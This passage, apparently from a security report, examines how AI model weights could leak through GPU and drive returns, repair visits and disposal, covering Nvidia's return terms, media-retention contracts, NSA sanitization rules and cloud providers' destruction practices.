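Some boards also have a separate security chip. Nvidia put one on six of its products, including a version of the A100, but a shortage forced it to also sell a version of each without the chip. Nvidia's *Introduction of Alternate Ampere PCIe Products Without CEC* explains that the part number is the only way to tell the two versions apart in a catalog. An owner that records only "A100" in its inventory can't tell from that record whether a board it sends back has the security chip.

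There is no reason to store weights on any of these parts, and they have little room for them. Nvidia's Jetson Thor, a computer module for robots, has 64 MB of startup flash memory. If a data-center GPU has a similar amount, that flash could hold about 0.006% of a trillion-parameter model.

The key in the fuses is secret, but it doesn't decrypt weights. Nvidia burns a different key into each GPU during manufacturing, and only one security processor inside the GPU can use it. The GPU uses other keys, derived from its built-in identity, to sign reports that prove it is genuine and has the right settings. A customer can check these reports before sending the GPU any data. A thief who extracted these keys might be able to pass off a fake GPU as the real one and trick an operator into loading weights onto it, but that would take a very capable attacker. The operator can't erase the key from a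 returned GPU, because the fuses are permanent, but it can easily guard against this attack by removing the GPU from its list of trusted hardware.

The keys that protect data on its way to the GPU are temporary. The GPU and the driver create them for each session, so they shouldn't survive a loss of power.

An insider who already has the keys could also use these chips to smuggle them out. Even a 256-byte settings chip could hold eight 256-bit keys. But that person would probably have easier ways to get the keys out of the building.

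### Statements of volatility and their limits

An owner would normally check all of this in the manufacturer's statement of volatility. Dell's statement for the PowerEdge XE8545 has 39 entries for memory that keeps data without power. Some are easy to overlook, such as a chip on the front panel that keeps a copy of the server's event log, and a slot inside the case for a USB drive, which the operating system can write to like any other drive.

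The XE8545 is a GPU server, but none of the 39 entries is on a GPU. Dell leaves out optional parts that aren't soldered to the motherboard and refers owners to separate documents for some of them. Dell's *PowerEdge XE9680L* support page lists a 2025 statement for a newer GPU server, and that statement may well leave out the GPUs for the same reason.

Nvidia does publish such documents for some products. NVIDIA (2025) released one for the Jetson Thor, which lists three memories:

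| Memory | Size | How to clear it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Main memory | 128 GB | Switch the module off |
| Startup flash | 64 MB | Erase it with a software command, then reinstall the startup code |
| Settings chip | 256 bytes | Overwrite it with a software command |

This is roughly what an owner would want for a data-center GPU, but it doesn't specify how long the module has to stay off. It also doesn't mention fuses, so an owner can't tell whether the module keeps any keys in them. Clearing the settings chip can prevent the owner from reinstalling the startup code, so clearing it is a poor choice for a part that someone else will repair. NVIDIA doesn't guarantee that the information is accurate or complete.

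Other manufacturers' statements contain obvious mistakes. Supermicro's *Statement of Volatility (SOV)* (2023) classes a server's CPU as non-volatile, but tells the owner to clear it by removing the power and the battery for five minutes. Dell correctly lists the two memories in one control chip as RAM and flash, then swaps them in a later table. These errors are harmless, but they suggest that nobody checks the statements very carefully.

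Supermicro says the management controller's memory can hold user data and recommends removing the power for two seconds to clear it. Some memory keeps its data for longer than that without power, so the NSA's one-hour rule is much safer.

On Nvidia's developer forum, owners have asked for letters of volatility covering a workstation GPU (*P6000 letter of volatility*) and six other graphics products (*Statement or Letter of Volatility*). When a customer asked about two network cards in *Letter of Vloatility*, the reply was that Nvidia doesn't typically publish these letters on the forum and that the customer should open a support case or contact a sales representative. A large buyer of data-center GPUs can presumably get a letter the same way, but someone who buys a few used boards may find it harder.

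Buyers would do best to ask Nvidia what a board keeps before they buy it, while the company could still lose the sale. The request should give the exact part number and ask about fuses, error records and any management controller, which a standard form may leave out. It should also ask whether the owner can clear each memory on a board that no longer works, because the instructions for clearing the Jetson Thor's flash and settings chip require a module that still runs.

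Until an owner has that letter, the best assumption is that an unplugged GPU module holds no weights and no key that would decrypt them, only keys that identify the GPU. NVIDIA's *Media Retention Services* (2020), a sales document, is more cautious. It warns that failed parts of the DGX A100 server might hold sensitive data, which is certainly true of the solid-state drives. No public evidence shows that anyone could recover weights from a GPU module that has been without power for an hour at room temperature.

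The assumption doesn't hold for a whole server. If the operator sends one back because a single GPU has failed, the drives, the security chip and any forgotten USB drive go with it. Sending only the GPU is much safer, if the support contract allows it.

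## Nvidia's repair returns and the contracts for keeping failed parts

When a part fails in one of Nvidia's DGX servers, the company often sends a replacement first and expects the old part back within ten days. A customer that doesn't want to return a drive holding checkpoints can buy a contract that lets it keep failed parts. At retail prices these contracts are expensive given how rarely drives fail, and an operator with many servers may do better to encrypt its drives or pay for the replacements.

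### From the fault report to the repair depot

The customer first opens a support case. According to Nvidia's support guide, an engineer must confirm that the part needs replacing before Nvidia begins a return merchandise authorization (RMA), its process for taking back and replacing a failed part.

In its *RMA Process* (2023), an older guide, Nvidia asks customers returning a GPU for system logs and the results of a diagnostic program. If the program finds nothing wrong or won't run, the customer should reinstall the board, try a working one in its place and test the suspect board in another server. Nvidia then asks which application was running and how to reproduce the failure. The customer's staff should check these files and answers before sending them, since they could reveal details of the network or the model.

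The diagnostic program probably overwrites any weights left in the memory that ordinary GPU programs can use, because it tests all of that memory and memory tests normally write patterns to every address. However, Nvidia doesn't offer the program as a way to erase data, and it may not run on a GPU that has stopped responding.

NVIDIA's *Services for DGX Products Terms and Conditions* (2023) sets out the rest of the process. Nvidia ships the replacement by the next business day after approving the RMA, often before the old part has left the customer. The customer has ten days from delivery to hand the old part to a carrier, in packaging that Nvidia provides. Nvidia aims to reproduce GPU failures and find their cause, so someone at the depot will probably switch the board on. Nvidia may use refurbished parts in repairs, presumably including some that other customers returned.

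Nvidia decides whether to take back one part or the whole server, so an operator should ask whether it can remove the drives before returning a server.

Companies that buy Nvidia's GPUs inside another manufacturer's server may return failed parts through a different process. In a support package for these customers, NVIDIA (2025) offers RMAs for networking equipment but only troubleshooting help for GPUs such as the H100 and B200. The server's manufacturer or reseller presumably handles GPU returns, so a failed GPU may pass through one more company.

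### Which parts the customer can swap

A customer that replaces a part itself controls the old part until it ships. The DGX B200 service manual lists the parts that customers can replace (NVIDIA, 2025). The list for the newer DGX GB200 is much shorter (NVIDIA, 2025).

| Part | On the DGX B200 list? | On the DGX GB200 list? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Data drives | Yes | Yes |
| Boot drives | Yes | No |
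| Memory modules | Yes | No |
| Network cards | Yes | No |
| Security chip (TPM) | Yes | No |
| Power supplies | Yes | Yes |
| GPUs | No | No |

Customers have to contact Nvidia about anything that isn't listed, and an engineer will often do the work. An operator that moves to the newer system may therefore have more visitors handling parts that hold data.

According to the B200 manual, customers should return failed drives and memory modules, but return power supplies only if Nvidia asks for them. The instructions for replacing a drive include a step to back up its data but none to erase it. The server's two boot drives are mirrored, so a failed one may hold the same files as the working one, including any login keys or crash dumps.

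DGX owners can choose to lock the data drives with an access key. A failed drive then goes back without the key. This is probably their cheapest protection.

Replacing the TPM briefly removes that protection, because the manual tells customers to disable drive encryption first. Until they enable it again, anyone who takes a data drive can probably read it. The operator's own staff should do this job, or at least stay with the server until the drives are locked. The instructions don't mention returning the old TPM, so the operator can probably keep and destroy it.

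### Who is responsible for the data

Nvidia's terms make customers responsible for removing their data, "as you deem appropriate", before a repair or return, and contain no promise that Nvidia will erase what it receives. The company accepts no liability for the consequences of leaving data on a product, and caps its total liability at the product's price. If a model leaked from a returned drive, the developer could recover from Nvidia at most a tiny fraction of what the model cost to train.

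Customers often can't erase a failed drive, and they may not be able to take a server apart to look for other memory. Nvidia lets customers swap easily removable parts but ends support if they tamper with the case.

Nvidia's terms don't specify who owns a failed part. They work like an exchange, in which the customer gives up the old part and gets the new one free. If the customer doesn't return the old part within ten days, Nvidia treats the replacement as a purchase and bills the customer the current list price. Nvidia can extend the deadline or waive the return in writing.

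This lets any customer keep a failed drive without a special contract. But another clause excuses Nvidia from obligations it can't meet because a customer didn't return parts. An operator that plans to keep its failed drives and pay for new ones should get Nvidia's agreement in writing.

### Contracts for keeping failed parts

Nvidia sells media retention services, which let a customer receive a replacement without giving up the old part. In 2018, NVIDIA offered two for its DGX-1 server:

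- **Comprehensive Media Retention** let customers keep failed parts that might hold sensitive data. They had to add it to a support contract, either when they bought the server or when they renewed their support.
- **Upgrade Media Retention** was for customers who replaced their Pascal GPUs with the newer Volta generation. They could keep the old GPU sled, the tray holding the GPUs, instead of giving it up as part of the upgrade. This service didn't require a support contract.

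By 2020, Nvidia had two services that let DGX A100 customers keep failed parts. The comprehensive one covered every component, and a cheaper one covered only solid-state drives. Both required an active support contract, and each reseller could decide whether to offer them. Nvidia still sells both for DGX systems and now offers the comprehensive service for network switches too, according to its *Value Add Support Services*. In a March 2026 datasheet, Nvidia says customers with active support can add such services at any time, so an operator that didn't buy retention with its servers may still be able to get it.

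Dell and HPE sell similar contracts. Dell calls its versions Keep Your Hard Drive and Keep Your Component, while HPE has Defective Media Retention for drives and a comprehensive version for other parts that may hold data. A right to keep failed drives may not cover a memory module or a motherboard, so an operator with servers from several manufacturers needs to check each contract.

### Whether "system memory" is a good reason

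Since 2018, Nvidia has said it offers these services because a part may hold sensitive data in its "system memory". That term usually means a server's main memory. Taken literally, the reason is weak, because both main memory and GPU memory would lose their contents long before a part reached the depot.

Nvidia probably uses the term loosely, since one of the services covers only solid-state drives. For drives the reason is a good one.

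For everything else, the argument depends on small chips that keep data without power. DGX B200 customers who replace a BlueField-3 card, a network card with its own processor, have to reset the new card's password. The old card may well store a password too. Switches can also hold passwords and keys, which ESET's study found on used routers, a similar kind of equipment. But an operator can change these passwords and keys once a part leaves, which costs much less than keeping the part.

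Keeping the old GPU sleds is harder to explain technically, because unplugged GPUs are very unlikely to hold weights. Some buyers may have had rules against releasing any hardware that had processed secret data, whether or not it could retain data. An operator worried that an intelligence service would look for traces in old chips might also want to keep every part. For most others, the drives are the important parts to keep.

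### How many parts fail

Nvidia doesn't seem to publish how many parts customers return. Meta's failure records give a rough idea of the scale, though they count interrupted training jobs, not replaced parts.

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days of training on 16,384 GPUs, about 78% of them from confirmed or suspected hardware problems. That is roughly 327 hardware interruptions, or a rate of about 2,200 a year. At the same rate per GPU, 100,000 GPUs would have about 13,500 a year.

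Meta's later job on about 32,000 GPUs failed less often. Salpekar and colleagues attributed 214 of its 678 interruptions to GPU compute, memory or temperature problems, 30 to drives and two to main memory. The table scales those shares to 100,000 GPUs, assuming eight per server. The last column instead uses their estimate of one failure every 18 minutes at that size, nearly three times the rate on the smaller job.

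| Yearly interruptions per 100,000 GPUs | At the rate of the 32,000-GPU job | At one failure every 18 minutes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All hardware | 8,200 | 22,800 |
| GPUs and their memory | 3,300 | 9,200 |
| Drives | 460 | 1,300 |
| Main memory | 30 | 90 |

Most of the GPU faults wouldn't lead to a return, partly because modern GPUs can work around damaged memory. When a row of memory cells fails, the GPU can permanently replace it with a spare row after a reset. Under NVIDIA's *RMA Policy*, a GPU generally qualifies for return because of failed rows only when this replacement fails, for example because eight rows have already been replaced in that section of memory, or 512 across the whole GPU. Blackwell GPUs can also switch to a spare memory channel.

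Operators also try resets and reboots before replacing anything. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025) covers 1,168 Nvidia GPUs at the University of Illinois over 855 days. Many serious errors needed only a reset or a reboot, and the staff replaced GPUs that repeatedly ran out of spare memory rows.

A count of interruptions can also include the same faulty machine several times. Salpekar and colleagues traced 37 interruptions from numerical errors to only seven servers. Some GPUs suspected of being faulty are also healthy. Exxact, which builds and repairs AI servers, says some A100s that customers sent in as faulty passed its tests and went back without replacement.

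But these records leave out parts that fail during testing, while idle, or without stopping a job. Newer chips may also need more repairs. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) cites research that found memory errors were 3.2 times as frequent per GPU on the H100 as on the A100.

IBM's average of 2% of servers crashing each month offers another check. At that rate, 12,500 servers would have 3,000 crashes a year.

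If between a tenth and a third of GPU faults led to a return, an operator with 100,000 GPUs would send back about 330 to 3,100 of them a year. Those fractions are guesses. Meta's hardware swap rate would give a much better estimate. *Architecting for Hardware Diversity* (2026) says Meta tracks that rate separately from its training failure rate, but doesn't give the figure.

The few hundred drives are still a bigger security problem than the GPUs, because they keep their data without power.

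### What retention costs

The British reseller Scan lists three years of drive-only retention for one DGX A100 at £4,774 (*NVIDIA PNY DGX A100 3-Year Solid-State Media Retention Service*). Comprehensive retention for the same server costs £43,285, about nine times as much (*NVIDIA PNY DGX A100 3-Year Comprehensive Media Retention Service*). Compsource, a US reseller, charges $103,453 for the comprehensive service on a DGX H200, probably for five years, judging by the part number. Large customers can presumably negotiate lower prices.

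If drives failed at the rate seen on Meta's 32,000-GPU job, about one server in nine would lose a drive in three years. For each failed drive it kept, the operator would have to buy nine drive-only contracts, which cost £43,000 in total. Even if drives failed three times as often, keeping each one would cost over £14,000. Paying for a replacement drive should be much cheaper, if Nvidia agrees to it.

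A small operator may still prefer the contract, because it gives a clear right to keep the drive and avoids an argument during a repair. Comprehensive retention also insures against a rare but very large bill. If Nvidia decided to replace a whole tray of GPUs, a customer without the contract would have to give up the old tray or pay the list price for the new one.

### Repair shops Nvidia doesn't authorize

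Nvidia can't legally repair or replace GPUs in China that US export rules ban from sale there. BNN Bloomberg's *In China, repair demand for banned Nvidia AI chipsets booms* (2025) cites a July 2025 Reuters report that around a dozen small Chinese companies were repairing them, mainly H100s and A100s. One company in Shenzhen fixed up to 500 AI chips a month, charged $1,400 to $2,800 per GPU, and had a test room with space for 256 servers. A second company could handle up to 200 a month, so together they could repair about 8,400 a year.

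Industry sources told Reuters that an Nvidia GPU generally lasts two to five years before it needs repair. For 100,000 GPUs, that would mean 20,000 to 50,000 repairs a year, far more than Meta's records suggest. Some of the GPUs in China had run around the clock for years without official support, and the repair companies have an interest in describing demand as high.

The report doesn't mention anyone recovering customers' data, but a shop that receives a whole server may get the drives too, and it has the equipment to run the server. A customer with a smuggled server would also find it hard to complain about a leak.

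Owners outside China may also need independent repairers, because Nvidia's support contracts for DGX servers end when the server changes owners. A board that an unauthorized shop has repaired could also be resold, and the buyer may not know who has worked on it.

### When a technician visits

Under Nvidia's standard DGX support, an engineer replaces some parts on site, and in some countries an agent does the work. The terms also let Nvidia ask for access to the building and a remote connection to the servers if it reasonably needs them. An operator should decide before a fault occurs which servers outsiders may access.

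An escort needs to understand the repair well enough to notice when a technician opens the wrong drive bay or connects something unexpected. The B200 manual's recommended tools include a laptop and two USB sticks, one for tools and drivers and one for the operating system. A technician could therefore have a good reason to carry devices that can store a large piece of a model. The operator can provide its own laptop and USB sticks and keep them afterward.

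Staff should also count parts and tools before and after the visit and record the serial number of everything that leaves. They need to check every drive in the server, including those unrelated to the repair. Otherwise a technician who came to replace a network card could leave with a boot drive.

An operator that keeps spares on site, such as drives, can get a server running again and then take its time deciding what to do with the failed part. *SIGMA* (2025) describes a cluster of about 2,000 accelerators where repair times depended mainly on outside servicing schedules. Nvidia sells spares for DGX systems, which the customer manages itself, but its support page describes them as customer-replaceable units, so they probably don't include GPUs.

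### Parts that come back altered

A replacement part could also bring altered firmware into the data center. Drives, network cards and motherboards all run firmware, and someone who changed it could try to copy weights or keys once the part was in use. The part may be refurbished, and it passes through service centers and carriers before it arrives. A possibly faulty GPU that is sent out for testing and returned as healthy has also spent days outside the owner's control. There doesn't seem to be a public case of anyone using a replacement part to steal a model, and the attack would take considerable skill.

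Spares make it harder to target a particular server, because an attacker can't easily predict where a part bought months earlier will end up. Staff can also install fresh firmware before using the part, although firmware an attacker has altered might interfere with the update. The test Nvidia recommends after servicing takes about 20 minutes and checks for faults, so a part with malicious firmware could easily pass.

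GPUs can provide better evidence because they sign reports about their own hardware and firmware, but these checks can raise false alarms. On some GPUs of the H100's generation, diagnostics can permanently disable a faulty memory channel to avoid an unnecessary return. NVIDIA warned that this changes the measurements in the reports, so older drivers could reject a legitimately repaired GPU. Operators should update the driver and rerun the check before deciding why it failed. If staff get used to dismissing failed checks as harmless repairs, they may also dismiss a failure caused by tampering.

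## Destroying drives and memory on site

An operator that keeps its failed parts still has to dispose of them. Destroying them inside the data center means no drive leaves intact, and it works even on a dead drive that no longer responds to commands. The strictest public rules are in the February 2026 edition of the NSA's sanitization manual, which covers devices that may hold top-secret information. Google, Microsoft and Amazon publish much less detail about their practices, and Google has begun moving away from destruction.

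### What the NSA requires for each kind of device

The manual has no method for erasing a drive so that it can be reused. It doesn't include overwriting, block erase or cryptographic erase, and under the NSA's definition, a storage device no longer works after sanitization. In practice, volatile memory is the only exception, because of the one-hour rule.

| Device | Methods the NSA accepts |
| --- | --- |
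| Ordinary hard disk | Degauss it and then bend or shred the platters, disintegrate it, or burn it above 670°C |
| Heat-assisted hard disk | Burn it above 670°C |
| Hybrid drive (platters and flash) | Disintegrate it, burn it above 670°C, or separate the two parts and treat each by its own rules |
| SSDs and other flash | Disintegrate them or burn them above 500°C |
| Magnetic tape | Degauss it, disintegrate it to about 2 mm, or burn it above 650°C |

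The NSA also publishes lists of machines it has evaluated, and these lists may allow other methods. A disintegrator keeps cutting a device until the pieces are small enough to fall through a screen, while an ordinary shredder usually leaves larger pieces.

Staff have to identify each device before they can choose a method, which can be hard because some SSDs and hard disks look identical from the outside. The NSA warns that data-center hard disks made after 2012 may be hybrids and that those made after 2020 may be heat-assisted, so staff need to check the manufacturer and model number. Heat-assisted disks contain a laser, and those sold in the US must carry a label citing a laser-safety notice. Staff can look for this label when sorting dead disks.

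For a hybrid drive, staff can remove the external circuit board, degauss and deform the disk, and disintegrate or burn the board. If they only degauss the drive, the data in its flash survives.

The NSA wants staff to destroy devices in bulk where feasible and mix the debris, which makes it harder to collect the pieces of any one drive. But waiting for a bigger batch keeps intact drives in storage longer, where a dishonest employee could take one. At the failure rates estimated from Meta's records, an operator with 100,000 GPUs might have between 9 and 25 dead drives a week. A weekly batch from a locked bin seems a reasonable compromise, if staff scan each drive's serial number when it goes into the bin and again just before destroying it.

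The NSA requires a separate review after destruction, before anyone releases the remains for disposal or recycling. An AI operator could do the same by having someone other than the person who ran the destruction machine inspect the debris for whole chips.

### Why degaussing fails on flash and on the newest disks

A hard disk stores data in the magnetic direction of tiny grains on its platters. A degausser applies a magnetic field strong enough to change the direction of all the grains, which removes the boundaries between bits.

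Flash stores data as electric charge, which is why the chips in the San Diego tests survived a degausser.

The newest hard disks store data magnetically, but they resist degaussing. Manufacturers fit more data on them by using smaller magnetic grains, and ordinary warmth can flip a very small grain unless it is made of a material that is harder to magnetize. In a heat-assisted disk, the material is so hard to magnetize at room temperature that a laser must briefly heat each spot just before the drive's head writes to it. A degausser works at room temperature, so it would need a much stronger field than it needs for an ordinary disk.

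Heat solves this problem because the iron-platinum coating typically used in these disks loses its magnetism at around 500°C, well below the 670°C that the NSA requires. The manual doesn't explain the higher figure, but many platters are made of aluminum, which melts at 660°C.

Few data centers could burn drives on site, because burning electronics gives off toxic fumes and would normally require a permit. An operator following the NSA's rule might therefore have to send its heat-assisted disks to an incinerator elsewhere with their data still on them. Heat-assisted disks of more than 30 TB are already on sale, and one could hold two full training checkpoints of a trillion-parameter model. If the NSA's current list has no machine that makes burning unnecessary, the operator could shred the disks on site and send only the pieces to be burned.

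Even on an ordinary disk, staff can't easily tell whether degaussing worked, because it also erases the marks that the drive uses to position its heads, and the drive stops working. A field that was slightly too weak could disable the drive but leave some data that a laboratory could recover. The NSA therefore requires staff to test the degausser before each session. A degausser with permanent magnets can lose strength for good after a hard knock or above 49°C, and one that uses electric pulses weakens gradually with use.

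Bending the platters after degaussing gives some protection if the degausser was too weak to erase them fully, because a bent platter won't spin in another drive. It also shows at a glance that staff have processed the disk. The NSA doesn't accept bending alone, since most of the magnetic pattern would remain.

### How much data a 2 mm fragment could hold

The NSA sets the particle size for flash in its list of evaluated machines, not in its manual. An earlier list, NSA (2016), required machines to reduce memory chips to "an area of four millimeters square or less", while Help Net Security's *Destroy solid state storage and optical media*, a notice about a machine for destroying flash, gives the agency's limit as 2 mm. The two agree if the 2016 figure is an area of 4 mm², which is a piece 2 mm on each side. The NSA also publishes a list of expired products, most recently dated July 2026,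 so an owner should check the current list of evaluated machines before buying one and periodically afterward.

Recent flash chips store very roughly 20 gigabits per square millimeter, so a 4 mm² piece could hold 80 gigabits, or 10 GB. Manufacturers often stack up to 16 chips in one package, and a piece that size cut through a 16-chip stack could hold 16 times as much if the layers stayed together.

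| Piece of flash | Data it could hold | Share of a trillion-parameter model at one byte each |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 mm square, one chip thick | 10 GB | 1% |
| 2 mm square, through 16 stacked chips | 160 GB | 16% |
| One whole chip of about 50 mm² | 125 GB | 12.5% |
| One whole package of 16 chips | 2 TB | Two full copies |

These amounts help explain why IEEE 2883 treats shredding as obsolete. The finished weights of a 7-billion-parameter model would fit on a chip fragment smaller than a grain of rice.

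Reading the data on that piece would be difficult. A flash chip reads its cells through long, thin wires that lead to circuits elsewhere on the chip, and cutting the chip severs those wires. A laboratory would have to measure the charge in each cell some other way, and the cells sit in a stack that is often more than 200 layers deep. At three bits per cell, 80 gigabits take up about 27 billion cells, and the laboratory would have to determine which of eight charge levels each one holds.

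Even if a thief could measure a fragment perfectly, they couldn't recover a file from it. The drive scrambles data before storing it and adds an error-correction code to each group of a few kilobytes. The fragment would contain only parts of many groups, so the codes couldn't repair them. The drive also spreads large files across many chips, and the map of where the pieces are could be on another fragment. If the drive encrypted its data, the thief would also need the key. Nobody seems to have publicly recovered data from a piece of modern flash this small.

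The thief would also have to find the right pieces. A 7.68 TB drive with 7% spare flash would break into about 820 pieces of this size, or about 50 if every stack held together. A batch of 20 such drives would leave between 1,000 and 16,000 pieces of flash, mixed with fragments of circuit board and metal.

Cutting a drive into small pieces protects a key less well than it protects model weights. A 256-bit key takes up only 86 cells at three bits per cell, so it could easily survive intact on a single fragment. The owner would then be relying entirely on the fragment being hard to read. That is probably enough against a criminal, but an owner worried about an intelligence service could burn the chips that held keys.

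The greater danger is a shredder that leaves chips whole. One built for hard disks may produce pieces several centimeters long, so a whole flash package could pass through undamaged. A data-recovery company could then connect the package to a chip reader, much as Ontrack does with chips from dead drives. An operator that shreds hard disks and flash drives in the same machine should therefore choose a particle size small enough to destroy flash chips.

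### What Google, Microsoft and Amazon do

In a May 2024 guide to data deletion, Google said its staff overwrote retired hard drives with zeros and then checked in several steps that they were empty. If staff couldn't erase a drive, they stored it securely until they could crush or shred it. Crushing bends a hard disk's platters but might leave an SSD's chips intact, and the NSA doesn't list crushing as a way to destroy flash memory.

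Google's *Cloud Data Processing Addendum (Customers)*, part of its standard contract, adds that at least two independent validators confirm each erasure and that Google logs the result by serial number. It doesn't say whether the validators are people or programs. Google also promises to put every retired disk through its erasure process before the disk leaves for reuse or destruction. That wording allows Google to destroy disks elsewhere, and Google doesn't promise in either document to destroy a dead disk in the building where it failed.

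Google was due to begin replacing overwriting with cryptographic erase in November 2025, according to *The future of media sanitization at Google* (Pescitelli, 2025). Pescitelli, who is in charge of information security at Google's data centers, wrote that overwriting was no longer sustainable because drives had become so large and complex. Google had been destroying every device that failed its checks, a significant number each year.

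Google encrypts user data in several layers by default, which makes the change less dependent on drive firmware. If at least one key has never been on the drive, Google can destroy that key even when the drive is dead. Pescitelli also mentions independent checks that the keys are gone, but doesn't describe them. A developer that rents storage from Google would need to ask for details and how far Google has implemented the change.

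Such a developer should also allow for the time Google takes to remove a deleted checkpoint from its drives. According to Google's guide, this typically takes about two months on active systems and at most about six months including backups. If a drive fails in the meantime, the checkpoint may still be on it. Google says it can make deleted data in its main file-storage service unreadable sooner by destroying the encryption key, including one supplied by the customer.

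Microsoft puts more emphasis on who handles the equipment. Two members of its data-center staff must supervise any storage media that leave the secure area, and authorized staff stay with the media until destruction. Shipments travel in locked containers with tamper-proof seals, and the recipient checks the contents against an inventory. Some equipment must be destroyed on site, depending on its sensitivity, but Microsoft also hires an outside company to destroy equipment.

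Microsoft's rules are strictest for hardware security modules, which store customers' encryption keys. If a customer can't erase one, or nobody knows what state it is in, staff remove the parts that hold data and drop them into a destruction bin built into the same rack. Microsoft promises that no data-bearing part from these racks leaves the data center. An AI developer could do the same with drives that hold its best model. With a bin in the rack, technicians don't have to carry drives to a shredder, a trip during which they could pocket a small SSD or swap it for another.

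Customers may have trouble finding out which method applies to their own data. Mayur (2021) posted *How does Azure delete the data* on Microsoft's public forum on behalf of a customer with sensitive files. Microsoft's documentation listed the grades of sanitization, but Mayur couldn't tell which one Microsoft used after a customer deleted a virtual disk. SymphonyAI, a software company, tells its own customers that Microsoft wipes drives using a method that complies with NIST's guide, destroys those it can't wipe and keeps records of the destruction.

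AWS, Amazon's cloud business, uses techniques from NIST's guide to securely decommission media that stored customer data, and keeps the media under its control until then. Media in a truck or another Amazon building could still be under its control, so this is a weaker promise than one to destroy drives on site. AWS also has an inventory system that records the owner, location and status of each piece of equipment.

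Amazon reuses some other hardware from its retired server racks. It sanitizes all storage media before staff at regional centers take the racks apart and test the components. Working parts, such as the Nitro cards in AWS servers, go back into its data centers. These parts may be safe to reuse even if drives aren't, because most of them can hold little customer data.

Amazon and Microsoft would rather destroy hardware that holds data than wipe and sell it, according to a Financial Times report summarized in TechRadar's *Tech giants found destroying thousands of data storage devices every year*. An unnamed Amazon employee told the newspaper that if one piece of data slipped through, "we lose the trust of our customers". Amazon declined to comment.

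Smaller AI developers often put their own servers in a building that another company runs. Equinix, one of the largest such companies, offers a shredding service, but it takes the equipment away in sealed, GPS-tracked trucks and destroys it elsewhere. Customers must wipe every drive before collection, which they can't do if a drive has failed. A developer with servers at Equinix would need to have encrypted its drives from the start or bring in a company with a mobile shredder.

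None of these companies publishes enough for an outsider to judge how well its process works, although AWS has outside auditors and Google audits each site regularly. NIST's catalog of security controls, reproduced by Open Security Architecture, includes an optional requirement that two people authorize each sanitization. This makes it harder for one employee to keep a drive and record it as destroyed, as long as the second person checks the serial number.

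### The case for destroying drives

The main argument for destroying a drive is that the owner doesn't have to trust its firmware. A specialist in data destruction wrote in Resource Recycling (2021) that anyone wiping an SSD is "at the mercy of this controller", because the same chip carries out the erasure and handles any attempt to check it. The 2011 tests and the flaws in self-encrypting drives show that the problem is real.

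Cigent argues that verified erasure is now a better option than mandatory destruction, and it has a commercial interest in that conclusion. But its *Verified Storage Device Sanitization as a Reliable Alternative to Device Destruction* acknowledges that the US government's requirements followed research in which standard erase commands, including Sanitize, often gave inconsistent results.

Destruction is easy to witness. A guard with no technical training can watch a drive go into a machine and see fragments come out, whereas a successful purge looks the same as a failed one. But the fragments don't show which drive they came from, so the witness has to match the serial number beforehand. The witness also can't see whether a degausser was strong enough.

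Destroying a drive relies on staff and machines instead of firmware. A technician might degauss an SSD, overlook the flash in a hybrid drive or use the wrong shredder. An owner can reduce the risk from both faulty firmware and botched destruction by purging each working drive before destroying it, because a thief could then recover data only if both steps failed. Purging takes little staff time, so it makes sense even for a drive that is about to be shredded.

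### The case for reusing them

SNIA and the Circular Drive Initiative, an industry group that promotes secure reuse of drives, both prefer purging to destruction. In a paper on reuse, the Open Compute Project says companies destroy drives despite a "near zero risk of data leaks".

That is too confident, and it fits badly with the same organization's distrust of cryptographic erase, which led it to develop L.O.C.K. The risk may well be near zero for a modern drive that has encrypted everything correctly and destroyed its key, but too little public testing exists to show how many drives do so.

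The environmental argument is stronger. Shredding a working drive wastes the energy and materials used to make it, and someone has to manufacture a replacement. Reuse also saves money, especially while storage is expensive. When a hard disk reaches the end of its life, the owner can take it apart and recover the neodymium magnets, as Pescitelli says Google now does.

Destruction companies and shredder makers profit from strict rules, while erasure companies and resellers profit from looser ones. Google would also save money by reusing more drives. Drive makers' interests are less clear, because reuse could reduce their sales, yet their engineers have helped write the standards that make it possible.

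### When a working drive is worth destroying

Whether an AI developer should destroy a used drive or sell it depends mostly on what a leak would cost. Suppose the drive would sell for $1,000 and a leak of the developer's best model would cost it $1 billion. Selling the drive is then worthwhile only if the chance of a leak is below one in a million.

A leak happens only if the purge fails and someone finds the weights and uses them. If a drive with leftover weights had a one in 1,000 chance of reaching someone who would find and use them, the developer could accept a purge that failed on up to one drive in 1,000. To show with 95% confidence that the failure rate was that low, a laboratory would have to purge about 3,000 drives, read all their chips and find nothing. If an intelligence service was buying every drive the developer sold, the acceptable failure rate would be one in a million,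 and the laboratory would have to test about 3 million drives.

Nobody seems to have published a test of even the smaller size. Drives with the same firmware also share the same bugs, so if one purge fails, the purges of hundreds of identical drives may have failed too. Destruction is therefore the better choice for drives that held a leading model's current weights, unless the developer encrypted the weights before they reached the drive.

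As the model ages, a leak would cost less. If it would cost only $1 million, the developer can accept a one in 1,000 chance of a leak, and purging the drive would only have to work most of the time to keep the risk that low. Shredding the drive would then be hard to justify.

A developer with valuable weights can still avoid much of the waste by purging its drives and reusing them inside the company. A failed purge then exposes data only to the company's own staff, some of whom may already have access to the weights. The developer can destroy each drive once it wears out and has little resale value.

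There is much less reason to destroy GPUs and ordinary memory modules, because the one-hour rule already covers their DRAM. An operator that followed the NSA's manual literally might still have to remove and destroy the small flash chips on a GPU board before releasing it. That would probably ruin the board, and it would protect only firmware and settings.

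## What AI security proposals say about repair and disposal

The main proposals for protecting AI model weights contain few ready-made rules on repair and disposal. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) lists discarded drives among the ways to steal a model, but none of the measures it names for its five security levels covers destroying drives. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) contains draft rules meant to stop the most capable governments. They cover visiting technicians in detail but leave out disposal. Both proposals rely on general US government security rules for the rest. Those rules work fairly well for drives but give operators little help with failed accelerators.

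### Discarded drives in RAND's report

RAND classes waste disposal as direct physical access, alongside breaking into a server room. It says an owner who throws away storage devices without wiping or destroying them gives an attacker "an easy and low-risk opportunity". In discussing less secure copies of data, RAND also mentions training checkpoints that nobody knows still exist, and companies that got rid of hard drives without properly destroying the data. Forgotten checkpoints are a problem for any disposal policy, because staff who don't know that a drive held weights may treat it like any other.

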